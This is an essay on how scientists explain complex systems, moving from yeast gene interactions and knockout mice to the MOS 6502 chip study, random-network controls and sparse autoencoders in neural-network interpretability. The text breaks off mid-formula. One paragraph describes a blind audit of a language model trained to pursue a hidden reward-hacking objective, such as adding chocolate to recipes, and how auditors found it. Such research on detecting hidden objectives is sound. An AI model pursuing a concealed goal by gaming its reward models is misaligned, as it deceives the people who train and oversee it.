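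In an aggregate, we can take away a part, measure the difference and call it the part's contribution. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, examines how scientists study systems that are not aggregates. In the book's terms, scientists often begin by assuming that the system's activity divides into simpler activities (decomposition), then look for the part that carries out each one (localisation). Both strategies may fail. In 1897, the chemist Eduard Buchner discovered that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without any living cells, and he attributed this to a single substance, zymase. Biochemists later found about a dozen reactions, each with its own enzyme, in which some steps use up substances that others restore. Buchner had assigned the activity to the wrong kind of part, but his mistake gave other scientists something definite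 to investigate.

Removal experiments make it easy to attribute an activity to the wrong part. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that a radio may howl when someone takes out a resistor, but that this doesn't make the resistor a howl suppressor. The remaining parts produce the howl, so to explain it we need to know how they work together without the resistor.

### When either part is enough

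Suppose a cell can make a vitamin it needs by either of two pathways. It survives if we remove one pathway but dies if we remove both. Someone who removed only one at a time would report that neither pathway matters. Yet both are causes of the cell's survival by Woodward's definition, because removing either one kills a cell that already lacks the other.

If each pathway makes half of the vitamin molecule, removing either one kills the cell. Removing them one at a time therefore makes each seem fully responsible for the cell's survival, much as smoking and asbestos each seemed responsible for most of the same cancers. Researchers could distinguish this cell from one that needs only one of its pathways by putting parts back. They could remove both pathways, keep the cell alive by feeding it the vitamin, restore one pathway and then stop the feeding. The cell would die only if it needs both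 pathways.

The number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of parts. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in all. Testing every subset at one a minute would take almost two years. If any one of three parts were enough to keep the system working, neither the 20 single removals nor the 190 double removals would reveal this, because at least one of the three would always remain.

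Near-decomposability can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the 20 parts form four independent groups of five, each group has 32 combinations, so 128 tests cover them all. But the researcher has to know the groups in advance, and she will miss any interactions between them if she assumes there are none.

### Twenty-three million yeast strains

Living cells contain a lot of redundancy. More than 80 per cent of the genes in brewer's yeast can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*. In the largest experiment of this kind, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues altered the genes in pairs to find out what single removals had missed (*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, 2016). They made more than 23 million double mutants from 5,416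 genes, about 90 per cent of yeast's genes. These genes form only about 14.7 million pairs, so many pairs must have been counted more than once, for instance with different mutations of the same gene.

The researchers deleted the genes that yeast can live without. For the essential genes, they mostly used mutations that make a gene work less well at higher temperatures, and grew the cells warm enough to weaken them without killing them. They then compared each double mutant's growth with the growth they expected from the two single mutants. Biologists in this line of research normally calculate expected growth by multiplying the two single mutants' growth relative to normal. If one mutation reduces growth to 70 per cent of normal and another to 60 per cent, they expect 42 per cent from both together. Growth slower than expected counts as a negative interaction, and faster growth as a positive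 one.

Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. At an intermediate level of confidence, an average gene had about 100 negative interactions, or 2 per cent of the genes tested with it, and about 65 positive ones. Essential genes had roughly five times as many interactions as nonessential genes. Most pairs therefore behaved about as expected from the single mutants, but predictions based on single mutants alone would have been wrong for hundreds of thousands of pairs.

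These numbers depend on the rule used to predict the double mutant's growth. If the losses added instead of multiplying, the two mutations above would together reduce growth to 30 per cent. If a double mutant grew at that rate, its mutations would show no interaction under the additive rule but a clear negative interaction under the product rule.

A negative interaction between two genes does not prove that they are substitutes. Costanzo and colleagues found negative interactions in 63 per cent of pairs of essential genes whose proteins belong to the same complex, a group of proteins that work together. Weakening two proteins in a complex can stop it from working even if neither could do the other's job.

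The best evidence for the map comes from predictions that the team tested in other ways. Each gene has a profile of all its interactions, and genes that work together tend to have similar profiles. Nobody knew what one essential gene did, but its profile resembled those of genes involved in cutting and finishing messenger RNA, the copies of genes from which cells make proteins. The researchers examined yeast with a faulty version of the gene, found widespread errors in this step, and named the gene *IPA1*. They also predicted from the profiles that six other little-known genes form a pathway that affects the transport of amino acids, and experiments supported that prediction.

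Grouping genes by profile produced a hierarchy much like Simon's. Small groups correspond to protein complexes and pathways, larger ones to processes such as DNA repair, and the largest to compartments such as the nucleus. A biologist can use this hierarchy to guess what an unknown gene does. But the map alone isn't enough to explain how the parts produce growth or to predict with confidence how a triple mutant will grow, and yeast's roughly 6,000 genes form 36 billion triples.

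About 1,000 genes had few interactions, but Costanzo and colleagues think others may appear only under different conditions. *Large-scale mapping of environmental-genetic interactions illustrates the dynamic nature of cell-cycle* also warns that most studies of genetic interactions test cells only in the standard laboratory environment, although the interactions may change in other environments.

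In human cells, researchers have so far tested a much smaller share of the pairs. *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles* reports that, of 17,724 genes disturbed one at a time, only 3,941 significantly changed the growth of one cell line. Tests of about 4 million pairs found about 89,000 interactions. Those tests covered 2.5 per cent of all possible pairs, according to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026), in which Maximilian Billmann, who led the work, says that researchers can't simply measure the rest and must predict which are promising. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* reports that choosing pairs from within groups of related genes produced 5 to 16 times as many interactions as choosing them at random. This is good evidence that genes in a cell form groups separate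 enough to make the search practical, but it doesn't show how many interactions between distant groups such a search misses.

### Mice with missing genes

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell thinks complex systems pose a deeper problem than redundancy. She bases her argument on knockout experiments, in which researchers disable a gene in a mouse's embryonic stem cells and breed mice that lack it. Boone reports that by 2012 biologists had linked about 8,200 of some 25,000 mouse genes to identifiable effects. But some knockouts make little or no visible difference. Mitchell cites a figure of up to 30 per cent, and other estimates run from 10 to 15 per cent.

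When a mouse seems normal without a gene, a spare copy of that gene may sometimes be the reason. Researchers can check this by knocking out the copies too. If the mouse still seems normal, Mitchell suggests, the remaining genes may have reorganised and now interact differently than in an ordinary mouse. In that case, the intervention has changed rules other than the one it was meant to disrupt, so modularity fails and the altered mouse doesn't show what the gene does in a normal one. Mitchell concludes that biologists need new concepts of causation, and that no single experimental method will suit all such systems.

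Boone thinks this goes too far, partly because an effect may exist without anyone having noticed it. The German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice and found previously unknown effects in 95 per cent of them. Mice without a certain hormone receptor seemed normal in growth, behaviour, reproduction and many other respects, until researchers running an unrelated stress test noticed that they took longer to dry after a three-minute swim. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as normal because of a defect in their glands. Anyone who had already decided that the other genes had compensated would have had less reason to keep looking.

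More testing doesn't always find an effect, though. Experiments under hundreds of conditions have found no effect for at least about 30 per cent of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms, according to *Comprehensive genetic interaction analysis of the Bacillus subtilis envelope using double-CRISPRi*.

Boone argues that when a system does compensate for a lost part, it often does so through feedback, which takes time. A spider that sheds a leg walks badly at first because its remaining legs still follow patterns suited to eight, and it recovers as it adjusts those patterns. A researcher who watches the spider immediately after the loss can see what the missing leg contributed. On Boone's view, the later changes are effects of the intervention and don't violate modularity.

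A house with a thermostat shows how experimenters can detect such compensation. If an experimenter removes the insulation in winter, the temperature dips and then returns to 20 °C as the heating burns more fuel. If she measured only the temperature the next day, she would conclude that insulation doesn't matter. She could avoid this mistake by measuring sooner, reading the fuel meter, or disconnecting the thermostat before removing the insulation.

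Researchers can't always measure the effect of removing a part before the system compensates. A knockout mouse has lacked its gene since before birth, so it may have finished compensating long before anyone examines it. Researchers can now switch off some genes in adult animals, so they can measure sooner. But some systems compensate almost at once. Language models, for example, can partly make up for a missing component within a single calculation. In such cases, researchers have to find the compensating part and measure or block it.

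Feedback can also produce the same behaviour from different parts. Boone cites studies of neurons that respond to inputs in almost identical ways, although the density of their ion channels, the pores that carry electric current, varies severalfold. Blocking one type of channel might therefore affect one neuron more than another. Even if Boone is right that modularity survives, Mitchell is still right to warn that, in practice, seeing no difference after removing a part is weak evidence that the part does nothing.

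### Lemons, limes and a cell built from scratch

Repairing, steering or building a system seems to demand more than removing a part, because the person has to produce a particular result. *Understanding the success of science* argues that such control can show that invisible things exist. For example, a physicist holds a charged object near an instrument with two thin gold leaves, and the leaves move as her theory of electric charge predicts. According to Pincock, this success can give her knowledge of the charges, provided she understands that the effect doesn't depend on her or her colleagues.

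A drug trial without a control group fails this condition. In Pincock's example, 90 per cent of people with a disease recover within a week anyway, and 95 per cent of 500 patients recover with a new drug. The 25 extra recoveries might come from the experience of being treated, so the researchers may have produced a real improvement without knowing what caused it. The physicist can use her theory to predict what charges will do elsewhere, such as bending a thin stream of tap water. If those predictions succeed, she has better evidence of understanding than she could get by moving the gold leaves repeatedly.

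How much understanding a repair demonstrates depends on how someone did it. A mechanic who replaces 20 parts one after another will eventually get the engine going without learning much about engines. If exactly one part is faulty and she correctly names it before she starts, that is stronger evidence, because a random guess would be right only one time in 20.

Steering a system is weak evidence of understanding it when the person can keep correcting her mistakes. Someone can hold a room at 20 °C by turning the heater up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm, knowing little more than that heaters warm rooms. The managers of the simulated sugar factory learned to control it without getting better at answering questions about it. Choosing a single heater setting in advance for a night of −10 °C would require much more knowledge of the house.

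Doctors controlled scurvy long before they understood it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sailors with scurvy different remedies, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind thought that damp air caused the disease by blocking the pores of the skin. The British navy began issuing lemon juice in the 1790s and almost eliminated scurvy, more than a century before chemists identified vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin. Because the navy didn't know why lemons worked, it couldn't predict how well another fruit would work. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so few people noticed the difference until 1875, when scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition that had taken lime juice. Some doctors then began to doubt that juice had ever worked.

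Biologists can build a living cell without knowing what all its parts do. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues announced a bacterium with only 473 genes. They had designed a reduced genome, synthesised it and put it into a cell. Their first design, based largely on what biologists already knew about the genes, had failed. They succeeded after disrupting genes to find out which ones the cell could live without, and they had to watch for pairs where it could lose either gene but not both. At the time, nobody knew the function of 149 of the 473 genes. The developers of a neural network know even less about its parts, because a training program sets the weights. Engineers who design a microprocessor can say what every part is for, so a microprocessor is a good system for testing what removing parts reveals.

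## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

A biologist who removes a gene from a mouse can't check her conclusion against a known answer. But she could try the same kind of experiment on a machine that engineers already understand. If the experiment leads her to a wrong or shallow account of the machine, she has reason to doubt her conclusions about the mouse. Researchers can also try a method on a system where there is nothing to find, such as a neural network with random weights, to see whether it still produces an apparent discovery.

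### Repairing a radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. He was following a schoolteacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. The biologists knew only that it was a box that should play music.

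The biologists buy many identical working radios, open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. Removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. Another laboratory discovers that some radios can do without this object but need one made of graphite, which it names the Really Important Component. The two laboratories argue until someone finds a switch that determines which object a radio needs. Anyone who knows radios will suspect that the two objects are aerials and that the switch selects the waveband. The biologists have found real causes, but they could list every part and connection, and the effect of every removal, without learning that radio waves exist.

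Lazebnik then asks whether they could repair the radio. If a part has burned out, they could see that it is black and replace it. But the radio may be silent because several adjustable parts are out of tune, which doesn't show in their appearance or connections. Suppose there are five such parts with ten positions each, and the radio plays only when all five are right. If two are wrong, adjusting one part won't make the radio play, and there are 100,000 combinations to try.

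An engineer could repair the radio, and Lazebnik thinks this is because engineers and biologists describe systems in different languages. An engineer's diagram gives the properties of each component, so she can calculate what the radio should do, while a biologist's diagram has arrows between parts but rarely shows how strongly one affects another. Some biologists object that cells are too complex for the engineer's approach, but Lazebnik answers that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one. Others say that biologists know too little to describe cells this way, but he thinks a formal description would show them what to measure. For example, when biochemists found that a measured rate differed from the calculated one, they knew to look for a missing enzyme.

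In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, the plant biologist Sophien Kamoun (2017) replies that biologists can "hack" living things without understanding them deeply, because the genome is separate from the organism as software is from hardware. This may justify editing genomes, but it doesn't show that removal experiments lead to understanding. The British navy also controlled scurvy without knowing why lemons worked, and later switched to limes, which were less effective.

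### A chip that runs three games

Lazebnik's biologists were imaginary, but *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports a real test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 switching transistors and their connections, and built a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game, without a player.

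They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to move or combine numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit that does the adding is made of simple adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of a few transistors each. Engineering students learn this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording asked how much of it the standard methods of neuroscience would recover.

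In the ablation experiment, the researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games when forced on. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The rest, nearly half the chip, made no difference. No transistor on the chip is dedicated to running *Donkey Kong*, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the transistors that stopped only that game were.

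A small adder shows how this mistake can arise. Suppose one game adds 3 and 5 while booting and another adds 2 and 5. In binary, these sums are 011 + 101 and 010 + 101. Only the first sum has a 1 in the same place in both numbers, so only it needs a carry. If we break the part that carries, the first game gets 6 instead of 8 and crashes, while the second still gets 7. The ablation correctly shows that the first game needs the part. But someone who knows that the part handles carrying can also predict that a third game will crash if it has to add 4 and 5, but will still run if it adds 4 and 3 instead.

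Jonas and Kording also treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as the "spike" of a neuron. They compared how often transistors switched with the brightness of the point most recently drawn on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to brightness. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but they knew that none of the five they displayed directly controlled it. They suspected that the pattern reflected different stages of the game.

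Next they looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet predictions that treated all 64 as independent failed badly. The same thing can happen with two coins and a lamp that lights only when the coins differ. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help us predict the lamp. If all three were independent, we would see two heads and a lit lamp one time in eight, but we never do. Neuroscientists find similar correlations in brains and often hope to learn from them how neurons interact. In the chip, such correlations occurred even though the transistors interact in very simple ways.

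The average activity of whole regions showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed. To trace the flow, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in *Donkey Kong* it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

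Two analyses used data about the chip's structure or activity on a larger scale. One grouped the transistors around the registers by their connections and identified several "types", including a group that stores information, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The other summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a combination of six signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the processor, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew, a reference that someone studying a brain does not have.

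Jonas and Kording conclude that the analyses found interesting structure but fell far short of the engineers' account. *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* takes their study as further evidence that reductionist methods can't provide a comprehensive understanding even of systems much simpler than the brain. Jonas and Kording draw a narrower conclusion, that current approaches won't lead neuroscientists to understand the chip, though other approaches might. Ablations would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation, such as addition, while they removed parts. If they had suspected that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

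### Whether a processor can stand in for a brain

Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a much larger scale. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 processor in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept the need for caution in generalising from one to the other, but argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to study. It has only a few thousand parts, it always does the same thing from the same starting state, and an experimenter can observe and alter everything in it.

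A method that fails on a processor may still work on a brain, even though the processor is simpler, because the method may rely on something that brains have and processors lack. For example, asking what a neuron responds to makes more sense if each area of the brain specialises in one kind of task. Jonas and Kording grant that such specialisation could favour the method, but point out that careful studies have found very varied responses within single areas.

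Ablation also looks worse on a processor than it might on other systems, because a processor runs whatever program is in memory. Much of the difference between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* lies in the game cartridges rather than the chip, so no ablation could have located a game in the transistors. An animal doesn't load its behaviour this way, so an ablation in a brain may have a better chance of finding a part with a special role.

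The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the same methods fail on brains, but much stronger evidence against a common defence of them. Neuroscientists often treat a strongly tuned neuron, a rhythm, or the loss of a behaviour after an ablation as a sign that they are beginning to understand the brain. The methods found equivalents of all three in the chip, yet led to almost no understanding of it.

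### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis, they found activity in its brain that seemed related to the task, because the analysis involved thousands of statistical tests with no correction for their number. If a scan covers 50,000 small volumes and each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 volumes will seem to respond even when there is no brain activity.

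In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has the same problem in a more serious form. They replaced the trained weights of the language model BERT with random ones, then recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, could also tell positive from negative reviews better than chance.

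Unlike the salmon, the random network contained information about what the researchers showed it. Suppose a unit receives a 1 if a review contains the word "awful" and a 0 if it doesn't, and multiplies this by a random weight of 0.7. A probe can then correctly predict a bad review from an activation of 0.7, even though the network has learned nothing about films. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove this kind of false discovery.

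Méloux and colleagues propose comparing every finding with what the same method finds in random networks. A researcher scores the finding in the trained network, repeats the analysis on B randomised copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network therefore has to do better than all 20 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, since p rises to about 0.095 if just one copy does as well or better.

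They ran this test with 20 random networks on three tasks. For film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. The third task used another language model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this task, they randomised the later layers and kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words when they enter the network. The last layers of the trained model beat the random versions, so the test doesn't reject everything.

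Failing the test doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about opinions, especially with only 20 copies to compare. Passing it shows that training made a difference, but not that the network uses the information. If the next layer multiplies a unit's activation by zero, a probe can still read the unit, even though the unit has no effect on the output. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the comparison with random networks a very low bar.

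### Plausible pictures and good descriptions

Researchers had used random networks as a check before. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. According to Méloux and colleagues, the maps could still look plausible after Adebayo's team had randomised the network's weights. A map that mainly traces the outline of a bird will look sensible whatever the network has learned about birds.

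Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same check on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x as a sum of directions from a large set,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

with most of the numbers z equal to zero. Researchers hope that each direction d, often called a feature, stands for a concept the model uses. They ask a language model to describe the texts in which a feature is active, then score the description by how well a language model can use it to recognise where the feature is active in other examples.

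Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. In many cases the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. They scored near chance only in a control where each word entered the model as fresh random numbers every time it appeared.

The control suggests why random models score so well. In an ordinary random model, the word "river" always enters as the same numbers, so a feature can be active whenever "river" appears. "The word river" is then an excellent description of the feature and deserves its high score, but it describes the input rather than anything the model has learned to do with it.

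Heap and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish trained models from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity, which is low if the feature responds to a single word and high if it responds to many. A feature active only for "river" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active for "river", "lake", "stream" and "pond" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models.

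Their results count against using an average description score as evidence of learned concepts, but the researchers don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Some comparisons favored the method. The descriptions scored noticeably lower for random versions of the smallest models, and other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. The objection to average scores doesn't apply to evidence that a particular feature responds to sarcasm in many different wordings.

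### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces many of these failures to a lack of identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its constants always predict different observations. For example, the lake's average populations were not enough to identify its constants, because doubling two of the constants left the averages the same.

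To apply the idea to explanations, Méloux and colleagues say that researchers must specify which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. The explanation's total error is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the smallest error. Suppose the questions are about a machine's output for the inputs 0 and 1, and the machine returns 0 and 1. "It returns its input" and "it squares its input" both have zero error. Asking about the input 2 would separate them. So would allowing only straight lines as explanations, but then the choice would rest on an assumption instead of an observation.

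Some of the same researchers had already counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The lamp and the two coins follow the same rule.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the interpretations of its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 on average, for a total of more than 45,000. Redundancy makes such numbers less surprising. If a network had three units that each computed XOR and any one of them were enough, seven different circuits would pass the test, one for each way of keeping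 at least one unit.

The researchers then started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. For each of two candidate algorithms, the researchers tried to match its intermediate steps to groups of units. They tested each match by changing the units' activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 matches that passed perfectly, with some for each.

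In further experiments, as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number further, but nobody can search a language model thoroughly enough to find out.

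Whether this matters depends on the claim a researcher makes. She can correctly say of each of the 85 circuits that it is enough to compute XOR, but she can't say of each that it is where the network computes XOR. If she had found only one circuit, she wouldn't know how many others she had missed. Méloux and colleagues note that someone with practical aims may be content with any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. That is reasonable if they have tested it on the changes they care about, because two explanations that give the same output for every input may still give different predictions for what happens when someone removes a unit or trains the network further.

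Stricter tests would rule out some of the rival explanations. The circuit search tested only whether the chosen part could do the task alone, not what the excluded parts did in the full network. Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because in these experiments simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, someone who may use any non-linear mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps can match any network to any algorithm. For example, suppose a unit's activations are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The unit seems to compute XOR if we read 0.5 and 0.7 as 1 and the others as 0, but it seems to compute AND if we read only 0.9 as 1. The unit only distinguishes the four input pairs, and the mapping supplies the outputs of XOR or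 AND, like the clerk's lookup table for the lake.

Researchers can prevent this by allowing only simple mappings, such as a single threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, this unit still matches AND, but no threshold makes it match XOR. This restriction assumes that the network stores information in a simple form. If it doesn't, researchers may miss an algorithm that the network runs.

### Hiding an answer for others to find

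Testing a method on a random network can expose false discoveries but not show whether the method would find something real. Researchers can check that by building a known answer into a system and seeing whether the method recovers it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding together about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the examples, setting each to look for the correct number of directions and to use the correct number at a time.

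When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions; one recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, which strictly limits how many directions it may use for each example, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers expect in real models, all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth recovered 43 per cent of the directions, and the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

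An autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong directions, because different sets of directions can add up to the same activations. If the true direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an example contains 5 units of it, the activations are (3, 4). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds them perfectly as 3 units of the first plus 4 of the second, although neither is the true direction. Accurate rebuilding is therefore poor evidence that the features are right.

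For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or limited how far those parts could move from them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to change specific facts in the model's output, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. But not all of the restricted versions were close to random. One allowed each direction to move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions.

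Researchers can also plant a whole algorithm in a network. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a program that translates a short algorithm into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then search the transformer for circuits and compare what they find with the algorithm. But its weights are much tidier than those of a trained network, so a method that works on it may still fail on an ordinary network.

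A blind audit comes closer to the real problem. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed errors. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned from invented documents that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective.

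With only four teams, this is limited evidence, and it doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference. The invented documents also described the supposed errors openly, so a team could find them with a text search. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. But the teams had to find more than a list of odd habits, because the model also exploited supposed errors that the documents described but that it was never trained to exploit. Someone who had found the objective could have predicted this behaviour, but not someone who knew only that the model added chocolate to recipes.

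## Evidence from inside trained neural networks

The three teams that found the hidden objective in the blind audit could look inside the model. A researcher with that access can record every number a network computes but can't study the numbers one by one, because the effect of each depends on many others. Interpretability researchers deal with this mainly by looking for places where effects add. They try to describe activations as sums of concepts, and they hold parts of a computation fixed so that the effects of the remaining parts add too. Their conclusions depend on how well these simplifications hold.

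Most of this research is on transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary units with a non-linear step, process each list separately. Both add their results to the lists, so each list is a running total of the results from earlier parts of the model. At the end, the model turns the last token's list into a score for each possible next token.

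### Concepts as directions

We can treat a token's list of numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the network represents concepts, or features, as directions in this space. If there is a direction for "female", moving the same distance along it leads from "king" to "queen" and from "actor" to "actress".

A network can represent concepts linearly and still be non-linear. Suppose one direction stands for rain, another for having no umbrella, and a later unit computes max(0, rain + no umbrella − 1). The unit outputs 1 if both values are 1, and 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. The concepts therefore interact in the later unit even though they simply add in the activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also stresses the crucial role of such non-linear steps alongside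 linear directions.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that researchers have found as directions in a network's activations, including the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. Some of the evidence comes from probes, which show only that a feature can be read from the activations. Interventions are stronger evidence because they test whether the feature affects the network's output. When researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

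A researcher who fails to find a direction may simply have looked for the wrong concept. In a network trained on Othello games, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

Other features have no obvious description as a single direction. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, so that Sunday is next to Monday. If Monday is at (1, 0), then going to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but going from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87), so no single vector represents "one day later". Lee and colleagues also list models that arrange numbers in a spiral, and an older type of network that stores the position of a token in concentric shells. In two models, researchers found linear representations of relations that often appear in text, such as that between a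 country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as that between a company and its chief executive.

These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a similar claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but argues that linear methods work well enough for some features to justify using them. Some features that matter for safety may be exceptions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions, so a researcher who has found one direction for refusal may have found only part of its representation.

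The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that evidence for one feature in one model doesn't show that the same is true of other features or later models. They review proofs of why linear directions should arise, but these cover only a model's last layer. They want researchers to state the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the test data for each claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

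### Separating overlapping features

If features are directions, a network can represent more of them than it has units, as long as few are active at once. Suppose two units hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the units hold (1, 0). To read a feature, we multiply the units' values by the numbers in its direction and add the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the right answer of 1, 0 and 0. But if the first two features are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are active at strength 1, the units hold (0, 0) and every feature reads as zero.

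Researchers call this overlap superposition, and it explains why a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo it by rebuilding the activations from only a few directions at a time. In a standard version, training minimises

(distance between x and its reconstruction)² + c × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …),

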